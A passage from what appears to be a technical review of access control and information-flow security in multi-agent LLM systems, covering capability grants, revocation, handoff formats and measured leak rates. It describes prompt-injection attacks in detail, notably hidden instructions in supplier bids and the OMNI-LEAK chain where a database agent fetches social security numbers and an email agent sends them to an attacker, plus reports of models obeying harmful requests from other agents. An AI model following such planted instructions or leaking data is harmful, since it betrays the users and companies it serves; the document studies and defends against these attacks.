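When the legal agent finishes and writes "ready" in the status record, every condition holds. If hidden text in the winning bid leads the agent to try to email the draft to an outside address, the action fails because the address isn't in $S$. This is true however convincing the text is, because the monitor doesn't rely on the model's judgment.

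The test has a gap because it checks labels and sinks separately. The legal agent is allowed to handle privileged advice and to write to the contract file, so the test would let it write the advice into the contract, which the supplier will read. A separate, narrower grant for writing to the file could exclude the advice label. But a clause drafted by an agent that has seen the advice should carry that label too, and the monitor would then refuse the clause until someone authorised its release, a step called declassification.

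### What an agent may hand on

DelegateGuard creates a new grant, with fields marked by a prime, only if it satisfies the attenuation rule:

$$p' \preceq p,\quad L' \subseteq L,\quad O' \subseteq O,\quad S' \subseteq S,\quad d' < d.$$

If someone tricks the orchestrator into adding an outside mailbox to the legal agent's sinks, the monitor refuses to create the grant, so the legal agent never starts work under it. Because a subset of a subset is still a subset, no agent can gain a sink that the user's original grant lacked, however many handoffs there are. Wei and Xiong prove the same for a more general model, assuming that software verifies every delegated credential and checks every effect against it.

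Attenuation is awkward for an orchestrator, because an agent can only pass on authority it already has. The orchestrator can't let the legal agent read the privileged advice unless its own grant includes the advice label and the read operation, but the access matrix doesn't allow the orchestrator to read the advice. One solution is for each read to require both a valid grant and an account that the document store accepts. The store accepts only the legal agent's account for the advice, so the orchestrator can delegate access that it can't use itself, but it can't give procurement access. Alternatively, the adapter could issue the legal agent's grant directly. The orchestrator's grant would then stay narrow, but revoking it would no longer revoke the legal agent's access.

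### Taking authority back

In DelegateGuard, revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it. Suppose the company abandons the purchase while the contract check is in the legal agent's queue. If someone revokes the orchestrator's grant, the monitor refuses the legal agent's actions when it gets to the task. Revocation matters because agent frameworks often queue work, and an agent can start a task long after the person who wanted it has changed their mind. The prototype's grants have no expiry dates, though Tran-Truong and colleagues note that a deployment could add them.

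Revoking everything further down the chain can cut off too much when an agent has more than one source of authority. Suppose the legal agent may open the contract archive on the authority of both the purchase orchestrator and another orchestrator that handles renewals. If the purchase orchestrator withdraws its delegation, the legal agent should still be able to open the archive for renewals. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, draw delegations as arrows in a graph $G$ that starts from trusted roots. Withdrawing arrow $e$ should cut off exactly

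$$\mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}),$$

which is the set of agents that a root could reach before the withdrawal and that no root can reach after it.

In replayed LangGraph workflows, 320 withdrawals of authority were selected because the affected agent had another valid source of authority. Revoking everything downstream of the withdrawn grant cut off all 320 agents, while VERA's rule kept all 320 authorized, as the definitions guarantee. DelegateGuard avoids part of the problem because an agent shared by several orchestrators, such as a legal agent, would hold a separate grant from each. A helper that got its authority only through the revoked grant would still have to stop.

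The system has to calculate simultaneous withdrawals together. If both orchestrators withdraw at once and the system checks each arrow alone, the other arrow still appears to support the legal agent, so the system revokes nothing. Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the cases they sampled in random graphs. Their rule also assumes that either source of authority is enough, so the calculation would be different if the archive required approval from both orchestrators.

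### How DelegateGuard performed

Tran-Truong and colleagues set up five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising a contract, reviewing code and updating customer records. In each, they put hostile instructions in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message from another agent. The instructions were meant to make an agent send data to an outsider, create an agent with more authority than its parent, or act after revocation. These combinations give 45 attacked workflows, each with a harmless counterpart, so a monitor that refused everything would do badly.

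DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless workflows. Both results hold by construction, as the researchers say, because every attack breaks a condition that the monitor checks. The results show that the code implements the rules, but not that the rules are sufficient. The same applies to a run over 517,401 emails from the energy company Enron, in which the monitor made no errors but decided by labels without reading the emails.

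The researchers also measured how often models followed the attacker's instructions. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 attacked workflows, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. These are small open models from 2024, and current frontier models would probably do better. The monitor blocked all of these proposals, and would have done so whichever model made them.

In longer runs with Qwen2.5-7B, agents exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. The DelegateGuard monitor reduced the number of attacked workflows that leaked from 38 of 45 to 9, and all 45 harmless workflows still finished. In one email workflow, the model proposed the same forbidden transmission again after a refusal, and the monitor refused it again. All nine remaining leaks were in code review, where the agent's permitted output is a comment that outsiders can read.

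Another comparison used 26 attacks, including several kinds in which the agent stays within its granted authority. For example, an agent might declare that a secret has no label, or leave the secret in shared memory for another agent to send.

| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that leaked, of 26 | Legitimate tasks blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 18 | 0 |
| Allowlist | Whether the sink is on the workflow's list | 3 | 0 |
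| Label checks | Whether data with this label may go to this sink | 3 | 0 |
| Output monitor | Whether the message contains the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | The full authorisation test | 3 | 0 |

On these attacks, DelegateGuard was no better than a plain list of permitted sinks. Both leaked the same three times, again through the public code-review comment. The output monitor leaked nothing but made the system nearly useless, because most legitimate tasks involve sending confidential text to the user or an internal record. Its result also overstates the protection it offers, because it searched for a known marker planted in the secret. A real secret has no such marker, and an agent can reword it.

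In ten other cases, DelegateGuard refused a transfer that the allowlist let through because the destination was on the list. In five of them, the agent tried to send its result after the user had cancelled the task. In the other five, the agent tried to send the wrong data. This too follows from the design, since an allowlist cannot represent a cancelled task or a label, but both situations seem likely to come up in ordinary work.

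All of these results assume that the first grant is good. When the researchers added a single outside web address to the grant as a sink, as someone might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, and only those that acted after revocation still failed. The monitor was correctly enforcing a bad grant. Leaving out an operation that the task needed blocked all 45 harmless workflows, but people would quickly notice that mistake. Nobody may notice an extra sink until an attacker uses it, so a person should confirm every new outside sink before it enters a grant.

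### Leaks through sinks that outsiders can read

Refining the kind of test DelegateGuard uses could not remove the code-review leaks. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that a monitor that ignores a message's content and length cannot stop a leak through a permitted sink that outsiders can read.

Suppose the monitor allows a harmless message, such as a public comment saying that a fix is ready. It bases this decision on who is acting, for what purpose, with which operation, labels and sink, and whether the chain of grants is still active. If the comment contained a secret instead and nothing else changed, the monitor would receive the same inputs, so it would have to allow the comment, and an outsider would read the secret.

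The proof assumes that the labels stay the same when the text changes. In the 26 attacks, the labels could stay the same even when the text changed to include a secret, because the agent declared its own labels and could leave one off. If trusted software assigned the labels and they survived every rewording, a secret with a forbidden label would fail the test. But even perfect labels wouldn't stop the agent from sending one piece of data in place of another with the same label.

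The procurement agent has read all three bids and may write to all three suppliers about them, so it could reveal one supplier's price to another. The monitor can't distinguish a letter that does this from one that asks for a delivery date. The company could issue three grants, each allowing the agent to use one bid only in letters to the supplier who sent it. But enforcing these grants would require software to tell which bid had influenced which letter, which it generally can't do once a model has read all three in one context window. The company therefore has to check the content of the letters.

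Sometimes a workflow can avoid the public sink. In 84 further attacks on workflows whose output outsiders could read, DelegateGuard leaked 36 times. When the researchers treated every legitimate sink as internal, it never leaked. The purchase workflow already sends the contract to a manager before the supplier sees it, but the manager then has to catch any privileged advice in the text.

### Restrictions lost between the policy and the token

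A valid credential can also permit something that the policy forbids. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The written policy records this correctly, but the system converts it into a token that permits sending mail without restricting the recipient. When the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail service correctly accepts the token as genuine and delivers the message.

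In the purchase, the policy might let the finance agent prepare one payment of 480,000 euros to the winning supplier's registered account. If the payment system only has a permission called "prepare payments", the token won't include the amount, the recipient or the limit of one payment.

Zhou and Zhang state what a correct conversion requires. Let $P$ be the approved policy, $M(P)$ the credentials and checks that implement it, and $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ everything those credentials and checks allow. The function $\alpha$ describes these effects in the policy's own terms, and $[\![P]\!]$ is the set of effects the policy permits. Then

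$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!].$$

The implementation must allow only what the policy permits. The payment token fails this requirement because it also allows a payment of 600,000 euros to someone else.

Wei and Xiong prove that such losses can only make a policy more permissive, at least when the conversion keeps the list of permitted actions intact, because each restriction either has an equivalent in the new system or drops out. Refusing to convert a policy that the receiving service can't fully express is therefore safer than converting most of it. The company can also enforce the missing restrictions before the request reaches the service. For the payment, a small program could hold the token so that the finance agent never has it, compare the amount and account with the approved policy, and forward only a request that matches.

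What a token permits can also change after someone has issued it. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding its data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. Every existing grant for the tool then permits a disclosure that nobody approved, so a change in what a tool does should trigger a review of its grants.

### Two agents spending the same allowance

Attenuation compares each new grant with its parent and never with its siblings. *AGENTCAP* (2026), for example, describes tokens with a budget of calls, in which a child's budget may not exceed its parent's budget $b$. An agent with two children can satisfy this rule twice and still exceed the total:

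$$b_1 \le b \quad\text{and}\quad b_2 \le b, \quad\text{but}\quad b_1 + b_2 > b.$$

Two finance agents with a budget of one payment could therefore still pay the supplier twice, as they could under the access matrix. AIP has the same gap, because its budgets limit each token separately and its verifier doesn't add up what agents have spent. The remedy is again a shared record outside the agents, where each agent reserves a payment before making it. In a draft proposal for an internet standard, *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) also says that a signed token alone cannot enforce a shared budget.

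Even a single agent can overspend an allowance by retrying. Suppose the finance agent submits the payment and the connection times out. The payment may have gone through, so submitting it again could pay the supplier twice. Conventional software gives every attempt at the same operation the same identifier, so the service can recognise a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent might not repeat the same operation after a timeout. It might split the payment in two or use another tool, and the new requests wouldn't share the old identifier. Tying the reservation to the contract number would help, because the contract stays the same whatever the agent tries next.

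Until the payment service confirms what happened, the shared record should list the money as possibly spent. Revoking the finance agent's grant during that time blocks another attempt, but it doesn't cancel a payment the service has already accepted. Revocation can't recall information either. If procurement has already sent a supplier a letter disclosing a rival's bid, revoking its grant only prevents it from sending another.

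## Writing the handoff message

A grant limits which kinds of data the legal agent may handle and where it may send data, but the agent still writes each permitted message. The message should leave out whatever the recipient doesn't need, and whether it leaves that out depends largely on who chooses the contents.

### Six forms of handoff

| Form | What the recipient sees | Who decides | How it fails |
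|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | The sender's whole conversation, including tool results | Nobody | Every secret the sender has read goes along with the task |
| Filtered history | The conversation without certain items, such as tool results | The developer who writes the filter | The sender has repeated a secret in its own words, and the filter keeps that message |
| Free summary | Whatever the sender writes | The sending agent | The agent adds background to be helpful, or drops a detail that matters |
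| Fixed fields | A few values under set headings | The designer picks the fields and the agent fills them in | A "notes" field lets anything through, or an unusual case has no field |
| Reference | An identifier, and the document itself if the recipient may open it | The system that stores the document | The document contains more than the task needs, or its name reveals something |
| Restricted question | An answer from a short list, such as yes or no | The designer sets the list and the answering agent picks from it | The answer is too coarse to use, or several answers together reveal the secret |

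Passing on the full transcript recreates the shared context window, so the procurement agent would read the ceiling and the bank details along with the finance agent's answer. Filtering the transcript only partly solves this. Suppose the finance agent opens the budget file and then writes, "The ceiling is 500,000, so the price fits." A filter that removes tool results would delete the file's contents but keep that sentence.

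Fixed fields let a person decide once what the message includes, before the purchase begins and before anyone asks for more information, instead of leaving a model to decide each time it writes a free-form summary.

A reference is safer than a copy because the document store checks the recipient's permissions. If the legal agent mistakenly sends procurement a reference to the privileged advice, procurement can't open it. A link that works for anyone who has it lacks this protection, because sending it amounts to copying a credential.

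A restricted question suits comparisons and approvals, such as whether the preferred price fits the budget. Both the question and the answer need limits. If procurement could ask about any figure, it could find the budget ceiling by trying one price after another, so finance should answer only about the preferred price.

### What agent frameworks pass by default

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, gives the receiving agent the entire conversation history unless the developer supplies a filter, according to OpenAI's *Handoffs*. OpenAI's guide to the Python version describes the new agent as taking over the conversation. Both versions of the SDK include a ready-made filter that removes tool calls.

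The toolkit also lets a developer define fields for the sending agent to fill in, such as a reason and a priority. The values go to the developer's code, for logging or similar purposes. The receiving agent still sees the whole history, so this is not a fixed-field handoff.

The toolkit also lets the main agent call the specialist as a tool, and the specialist works from the text in the call. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this arrangement when the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer. It is a better starting point for separated agents, although the main agent reads every answer the specialist returns.

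Docker, the software container company, gives agents a handoff tool with one parameter, the name of the next agent. Calling it switches the conversation to that agent, so the sender can't use the tool to write a narrower brief. In Claude Code, by contrast, a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) begins with a fresh context that excludes the main conversation and returns only its final report, according to UT Austin's teaching slides *Sequential subagents*.

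*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reviewed several other frameworks. In CrewAI, messages between agents carried the full context of the task. In MetaGPT, every agent in a workflow could see the messages of every role, and in AutoGPT, any step could read anything in memory. These findings apply to particular versions, so a developer should check the current version by looking at what arrives in the recipient's context window.

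Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025 so that agents from different companies could work together. The sender composes a message from text, files or structured data. A2A doesn't include the sender's transcript by default, and the recipient can't see the sender's memory or tools. Messages can share an identifier that groups them into one context, so a recipient may combine a new message with what it kept from earlier ones.

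AWS's *Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* says that protocols such as A2A give agents a shared vocabulary for the task, the completed work and the reason for the handoff. But this vocabulary doesn't limit what the sender includes, so an agent using A2A can still paste its entire conversation into a message.

### Full context or selected evidence

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises companies to transfer tasks between agents "with full context", because a recipient with too little context has to ask for more, repeat the sender's work, or guess. It recommends a structured package containing the task description, completed work, items from memory and the reason for the handoff. The format should have a version number so that the recipient can reject malformed packages.

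The UT Austin slides give nearly opposite advice, that a subagent should get evidence and not history. Their main example is a reviewer checking another agent's code. A reviewer that has read the builder's reasons for each choice will tend to agree with them, while one that sees only the changed code can judge it independently. The delegating agent writes the objective, the expected output, the permitted tools and the boundaries, including when to stop.

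The slides also warn against passing on summaries of summaries. Source links, qualifiers and open questions tend to disappear first, and eventually only the conclusion is left. The remedy is to save the original evidence in a file and give each agent the file's location.

AWS's advice is meant to avoid repeated work and the slides' advice is meant to produce independent judgment, so neither is mainly about keeping secrets. Both recommend a defined structure over a loose retelling, which also suits separated agents, but each piece of advice needs a change to work for them.

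In AWS's package, "completed work" and "items from memory" are open-ended. The finance agent's completed work was to compare a price with 500,000 euros, so describing it faithfully would reveal the ceiling. AWS also suggests monitoring how completely context transfers. Measuring this against everything the sender knows would reward sharing too much, so a company could instead count how often recipients have to ask a follow-up question.

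Passing a file by location works only if the agents don't share a folder, because otherwise the recipient could read everything stored beside the file.

### How much agents tell one another

AgentLeak measures what agents pass on when they decide for themselves. It contains 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each has a task, a store of sensitive fields and a list of the few fields the task requires. The typical store has 29 fields, of which the task needs three. To book a follow-up appointment, for example, an agent needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis.

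El Yagoubi and colleagues ran the scenarios on five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral Large. This gave 4,979 usable traces, or records of everything that happened in a run. Each trace covers the same task done by a single agent and by a coordinator and worker pair. Software then searched for known markers and standard formats such as card numbers, and another language model looked for paraphrases.

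| Where sensitive data appeared | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory of the two agents | 46.7% |

Splitting the work reduced leaks in the final answer, but the agents often leaked information to one another. In 41.7% of traces, the final output was clean while a message or the shared memory contained something it shouldn't have, so a company that checked only final answers would have missed these leaks. Agents leaked information to one another in 28.1% of traces for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% for Mistral Large. About 82% of the classified leaks were paraphrases, which a filter looking for exact values would miss.

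A smaller test compared defences in scenarios without an attacker:

| Defence | Final output leaked | Internal channels leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| Role separation | 22% | 28% |
| Filter on final output | 1% | 31% |

Role separation more than halved leaks in the final output but hardly changed what passed between agents. In the purchase example, giving the finance agent its own role likewise doesn't stop it from writing the ceiling into a message. Checking the messages themselves worked much better. In another test, a program masked every field that the recipient's task didn't require, which cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

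The headline figures need some caution because the models date from 2024 and every team had just two agents. The definition of a leak is also strict, covering any unneeded field that one agent sends another, even if both belong to the same company and nobody else reads the message. The 68.8% is therefore a rate of unnecessary sharing, and far fewer of these cases would be breaches in the usual sense.

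One explanation in the paper also conflicts with its data. In a separate attack-free test of four frameworks, messages between agents leaked something in only 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the full set's higher overall rate to its attacks. But messages leaked in 69.3% of the full set's attack-free traces, slightly more than the overall rate, so attacks can't explain the difference. Perhaps the two tests used different kinds of scenario. Comparisons within each test are more reliable than any single percentage.

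### Newer measurements with more agents

In October 2026, Ogundoyin and Ikram reused 485 of these scenarios in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* to study larger teams. They tracked one protected fact per scenario and added agents with no permission to receive it. Adding agents mostly changed who received the fact. The share of scenarios with a leak somewhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but even without an attacker, the fact reached at least one of the added agents in 35.3% to 49.9% of scenarios, depending on how the agents were connected.

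Those runs used Qwen3-32B. The fact reached an added agent in 9.3% to 11.5% of scenarios with Gemini 3.7 Flash and in 57.1% to 65.8% with GPT-5 mini, so newer models do not necessarily leak less. In the Gemini runs, agents rarely forwarded structured details such as account numbers and salaries (3.7% of the time at most), but they forwarded confidential strategy 27.6% of the time and internal notes 36.4%. In the purchase, the lawyers' advice may therefore be more likely to leak than the bank details.

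Agents disclosed the protected fact in 25.9% of the turns in which they were asked to confirm something, and in no more than 2.7% of other kinds of turn. A finance agent that would never volunteer the ceiling might still confirm it when procurement asks whether it is 500,000.

The framework made a large difference as well. With the same model and scenarios, Ogundoyin and Ikram found the following leak rates:

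| Framework | Leak rate |
|---|---|
| AutoGen | 43.4% |
| LangChain | 25.5% |
| LangGraph | 23.7% |
| CrewAI | 21.0% |
| Semantic Kernel | 0.7% |
| LlamaIndex | 0.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.5% |
| Google ADK | 0.3% |

The result for OpenAI's toolkit is surprising because the toolkit passes the whole history by default. The researchers looked for the fact in recorded events such as messages and tool calls, which may not capture everything in a recipient's context window. A low rate here is therefore weak evidence that a framework keeps agents separate.

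How a framework carries information forward also matters. In one seven-agent hierarchy, when all the added agents could receive the fact only through an intermediary, it reached one of them in 2.8% of AutoGen runs. When at least one had direct contact with the agent that held the fact, the rate was 34.0%. In LangGraph the rates were 60.3% and 55.9%. AutoGen agents have to restate information in each message, while LangGraph keeps it in a shared state that later agents can read. Ogundoyin and Ikram think this probably explains the difference, though they haven't ruled out other causes.

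They also built a filter that checks who will receive each piece of information. It reduced unauthorised disclosures from 96.7% of the test cases to 29.25%, while letting through 94.1% of the authorised ones. Removing every sensitive item regardless of recipient reduced unauthorised disclosures to a similar level (28.3%) but let through only 20.5% of the authorised ones. In 95.5% of the cases that still leaked, the filter had not detected the sensitive information. Any filter that searches free text has this weakness, which is a good reason to avoid free text where a few fields would do.

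### Telling one agent to trust another

Developers often describe other agents in an agent's instructions, for example by calling the procurement agent a trusted colleague. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested how such descriptions affect disclosure. In 19 invented scenarios, set in companies, on deep-sea expeditions and in a Mars colony, one agent held sensitive information and another asked it for help. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to low, default or high, and counted how often the first agent revealed more than the minimum across 1,488 conversations.

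| Model | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

For every model except Llama, most of the increase came between low and default trust. An agent with ordinary instructions may therefore behave much like one told to trust its colleagues. Urgent or unexpected requests led to over-disclosure 41% of the time, compared with 20% for impersonation attempts, perhaps because agents recognised impersonation more easily.

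Xu, Qi and colleagues also tried two defences on DeepSeek and Llama. One divided the secret among several agents, and the other added a guardian agent to check each message before it was sent. At high trust, either defence cut Llama's rate from 71% to below 40%, and DeepSeek's from 50% to about 40%. These rates are still far too high when the secret is a budget ceiling.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of trust, because its design linked higher trust to weaker refusals and more detailed answers. Its strict scoring also counts some reasonable disclosures as over-disclosure, such as a manager giving a trusted employee the door code to a burning warehouse so that the employee can help move the gold stored there. The paper reports that trust made agents more successful at their tasks, but its success rates for Llama are identical to its disclosure rates, so they don't support a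 trade-off between task success and disclosure.

Telling agents to be careful doesn't solve the problem either. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, placed thousands of agents in a simulated social network, where the leak rate stayed above 37.8% even with explicit privacy instructions. Agents were eight times more likely to disclose sensitive information after seeing another agent do so. A social network is very different from a purchase, but in both cases it seems safer to specify what each recipient may receive than to describe how much the sender should trust that recipient.

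### The same handoff as a summary and as fields

Suppose the legal agent finds that the company can't sign until the preferred supplier, which bid 480,000 euros, proves it has liability insurance. The legal agent can't write to suppliers, so it has to ask the procurement agent. Its grant for the contract check described earlier listed only the contract file and the status record as sinks, so the company must first add the procurement agent as a sink to that grant and to the orchestrator's.

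As a free summary, the handoff might read:

> The preferred supplier needs to send us a liability insurance certificate for at least 1 million euros by 12 March. Our lawyers want this because they think the liability clause in our draft is weak. If the supplier objects, our lawyers would accept a cap of 480,000 euros. They also doubt that we could enforce the penalties for late delivery. We need the certificate on time because our current software licence runs out on 31 March.

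This contains eight facts, but procurement needs only four: the supplier, the document, the minimum cover and the deadline. The other four are the weak clause, the acceptable cap, the doubtful penalties and the end of the current licence. The first three of these come from the privileged advice, and the supplier would learn from the last that the company is short of time. Even with no attacker involved, an agent could include all four simply to explain why the request matters.

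As fixed fields, the same handoff looks like this:

| Field | Permitted values | Value sent |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | One of the three bidders | The 480,000-euro bidder |
| Document | A list of standard documents | Liability insurance certificate |
| Minimum cover | 1, 2 or 5 million euros | 1 million euros |
| Deadline | A date | 12 March |

This version contains only the four facts procurement needs. Limiting the permitted values matters as much as choosing the fields. If "minimum cover" accepted any number, the legal agent could enter 480,000 by mistake and reveal the cap. The fields also can't hold an instruction that the legal agent picked up from text hidden in the winning bid.

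The fixed-field version is less flexible. If the supplier asks why it needs insurance, procurement can't answer. If the supplier offers a guarantee from its parent company instead, no field covers that. Procurement would have to return the task with a code such as "supplier proposes an alternative" and a reference to the supplier's letter, which the legal agent would need permission to open. Adding a "notes" field would be easier, but it would bring back the free-form summary.

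### Choosing the data before the conversation begins

Fixed fields suit handoffs that a designer can predict. For more varied work, a model can choose which data to share, as long as it does so before the other party can influence it. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach for personal assistants that deal with outsiders, for example when booking a restaurant table.

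They wanted to stop an attack called context hijacking. Whether an assistant should share a fact depends on the situation, so the outsider invents a situation in which sharing would be right. For example, a restaurant has no reason to know about a customer's illness, but it might claim there is a medical emergency to learn about it.

AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. The first is called the minimiser and reads the user's task $t$ and all the user's data $U$. It selects the data that the task requires:

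$$U_{\min} = M(t, U).$$

The second model talks to the outsider. It receives the outsider's question $q$, the task and only the selected data:

$$\text{answer} = A(q, t, U_{\min}).$$

The question $q$ doesn't appear in the first equation, so nothing the outsider writes can affect the selection. A persuasive story may still fool the second model, but that model can reveal only what is in $U_{\min}$.

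With Gemini Ultra, an ordinary assistant protected 94% of the data it should have withheld, but only 45% after a single hijacking question. AirGapAgent protected 97% under the same attack. The test used 2024 models and 20 invented users with 26 fields each, and the outsider asked one question at a time.

If the minimiser selects too much, the extra data is open to attack, and if it selects too little, the task may fail. Bagdasarian and colleagues handle the second case by asking the user to approve one more field. In the purchase, a manager would have to approve these requests, and might start doing so without much thought if they came too often.

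AirGapAgent also assumes that the user's data is trustworthy, but the legal agent's data includes a supplier's bid. A minimiser that read the bid could follow instructions hidden in it. The company can avoid this by showing the minimiser only the task and the names of the available fields, then having ordinary software copy the values.

### Selecting the least revealing version

*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses between different versions of the same information. In its example, one agent knows why someone can't attend a meeting, while the coordinator needs only a time that works. A pattern of unavailable hours can suggest the reason even if words such as "medical" are deleted. The system therefore prepares several versions, which may include the full explanation, a redacted summary, a single fact such as one free time, and a receipt confirming that a task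 is complete.

From the list of candidates $D$, it picks

$$d^* = \arg\min_{d \in D} R(d) \quad \text{such that } d \text{ is permitted and sufficient},$$

where $R(d)$ is the estimated risk of sending version $d$. In other words, it sends the least risky version that still lets the recipient do its job. If none qualifies, the system can ask a trusted program to do the private part of the work, ask the user, or send nothing. The result is the minimum only among the versions that the application generates. If developers never provide for a yes-or-no version, the system can't choose one.

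Each message also carries conditions that specify its purpose, recipient and expiry time, where the recipient may send it, and whether anyone may store it in memory. A reference monitor checks these conditions whenever an agent tries to use the information again. Xu, Fan and colleagues compared identical messages with and without the conditions. Both versions reached the intended recipient, but only the version with conditions stopped agents from forwarding the message improperly, logging it, storing it or retrieving it after it expired.

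For the insurance request, the conditions might let procurement use the four fields only in letters to the preferred supplier, and only until 12 March. These conditions can't remove what is already in a model's context window.

### Legal duties to share less

El Yagoubi and colleagues base their strict definition of leakage on data minimisation, the legal duty to use no more personal data than a purpose requires. They cite the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Quebec's Law 25 and HIPAA, the US law on health information. Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the duty, and Article 25 requires organisations to design data protection into their systems. HIPAA has a "minimum necessary" standard, with exceptions such as disclosures to a doctor for treatment.

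On a strict reading, a scheduling agent that sends another agent a patient's full medical history could break these rules even if no outsider sees the message. El Yagoubi and colleagues stress that regulators and legal scholars have yet to settle how the rules apply to messages between agents. A company that handles personal data should probably not assume these messages are exempt.

In the purchase, these duties may well cover parts of the bids, but they don't cover the ceiling, which isn't personal data. The bids are likely to name the suppliers' employees and could include the CVs of the people who would install the software. The legal agent may need the name of the person who will sign the contract, but the finance agent needs none of the names. With fixed fields, the company could show a regulator exactly which personal data each agent receives and why.

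## Keeping untrusted text from becoming the next agent's instructions

Fixed fields keep hidden instructions out of a handoff, but some tasks need free text. The legal agent has to compare the draft contract with the winning bid, which a supplier wrote. If hidden instructions in the bid take control of an agent, separate permissions limit what that agent can do, but they help much less if it can pass the instructions on to another agent.

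### How separation contains a hijacked agent

If hidden text in a bid takes over the procurement agent, the agent still has only its own permissions. It could favour one supplier or try to put a rival's price in a letter, but it couldn't access the company's own secrets or the payment system. If one agent did all the purchasing work, the same text could take over an agent with access to all of these.

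To do more damage, the attacker needs another agent's permissions and can get them through handoffs. An agent treats messages from other agents as requests because its job is to carry them out, and it usually can't tell whether the text originally came from a manager or a supplier. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that subagents carry out an orchestrator's instructions without verifying them independently. It also describes attackers compromising a low-privilege agent and using it to send instructions to agents above it or at its own level.

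Models can be more susceptible to harmful requests from other agents than from documents. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, found that all 18 models they tested carried out a harmful request from another agent, including models that had refused the same request from a user or a document. A model failed if it complied even once in up to 18 attempts, so the result doesn't show how often models would comply.

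*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports that hostile instructions in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. That figure is probably high for a current system, because the models date from 2024 and the paper reports the worst result among three models for each kind of attack. Signing every message and recording its origins cut the rate to 2.8%. A signature stops an outsider from posing as an agent, but a hijacked agent can still sign a poisoned message. The record of origins seems more useful here, because it can show that part of a message came from a supplier.

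A cautious designer treats messages from other agents as untrusted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a threat model in which only the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user's direct input count as trusted, which excludes other agents' earlier outputs and stored memory.

Training a model to resist injections helps less when another agent reads the untrusted text for it. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) discusses Meta-SecAlign, a defence that gives a model a separate input for untrusted data and trains it to ignore any instructions there. The defence assumes the model reads the untrusted data itself. In some newer systems, a subagent reads a web page and hands back its internal model state instead of text, so the protected agent answers without reading the page. An ordinary text summary can cause a similar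 problem if the software delivers it as part of the protected agent's instructions.

### OMNI-LEAK: one planted text, three agents

Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) showed in *OMNI-LEAK* that working access controls don't prevent this kind of attack. They built a system in which an orchestrator gives tasks to a database agent, which answers questions about employees, and an email agent, which sends messages. The employee data is split between a public table and a private one that includes social security numbers. The database agent can open the private table only when the person using the system has the right to see it, so an attacker without that right can't get the numbers by asking for them.

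The attacker puts instructions in a text field of the public table and waits for a privileged employee to ask something ordinary, such as which department a colleague works in. The database agent reads the field while looking up the answer, follows the instructions and uses the employee's access rights to fetch the private numbers. Its reply to the orchestrator includes the numbers and a request to forward them. The orchestrator passes both to the email agent, which sends the numbers to the attacker.

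The database agent couldn't send email and the email agent couldn't open the database, but the orchestrator connected them, as it would for any legitimate task that needed both. A grant covering only the public table would have blocked the theft, but the system based access on who was asking rather than on what the task needed.

Naik and colleagues tested five models from 2025, with 3,000 runs each. They wrote ten attacks, each in one version for an attacker who knows the layout of the database and another for an attacker who doesn't. They combined these with five ordinary questions and three database sizes, and ran every combination ten times. Their main measure is the expected number of queries per successful attack:

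$$E = \left\lceil \frac{\text{total runs}}{\text{runs in which the attack succeeded}} \right\rceil.$$

These are the results for the medium-sized database:

| Model | $E$, attacker knows the layout | $E$, attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 20 |
| o4-mini | No success | No success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No success | No success |

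Database size made little difference, although o4-mini did leak once in 500 runs on the smallest database. Hiding the layout from the attacker helped somewhat, but not enough to rely on. The attacks also reduced accuracy on the employee's questions. When the attacker knew the layout, GPT-4.1 answered 63.4% correctly, compared with 98% without an attack. An alert employee might notice, but perhaps only after the email had been sent.

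### The model that resisted, until the exit changed

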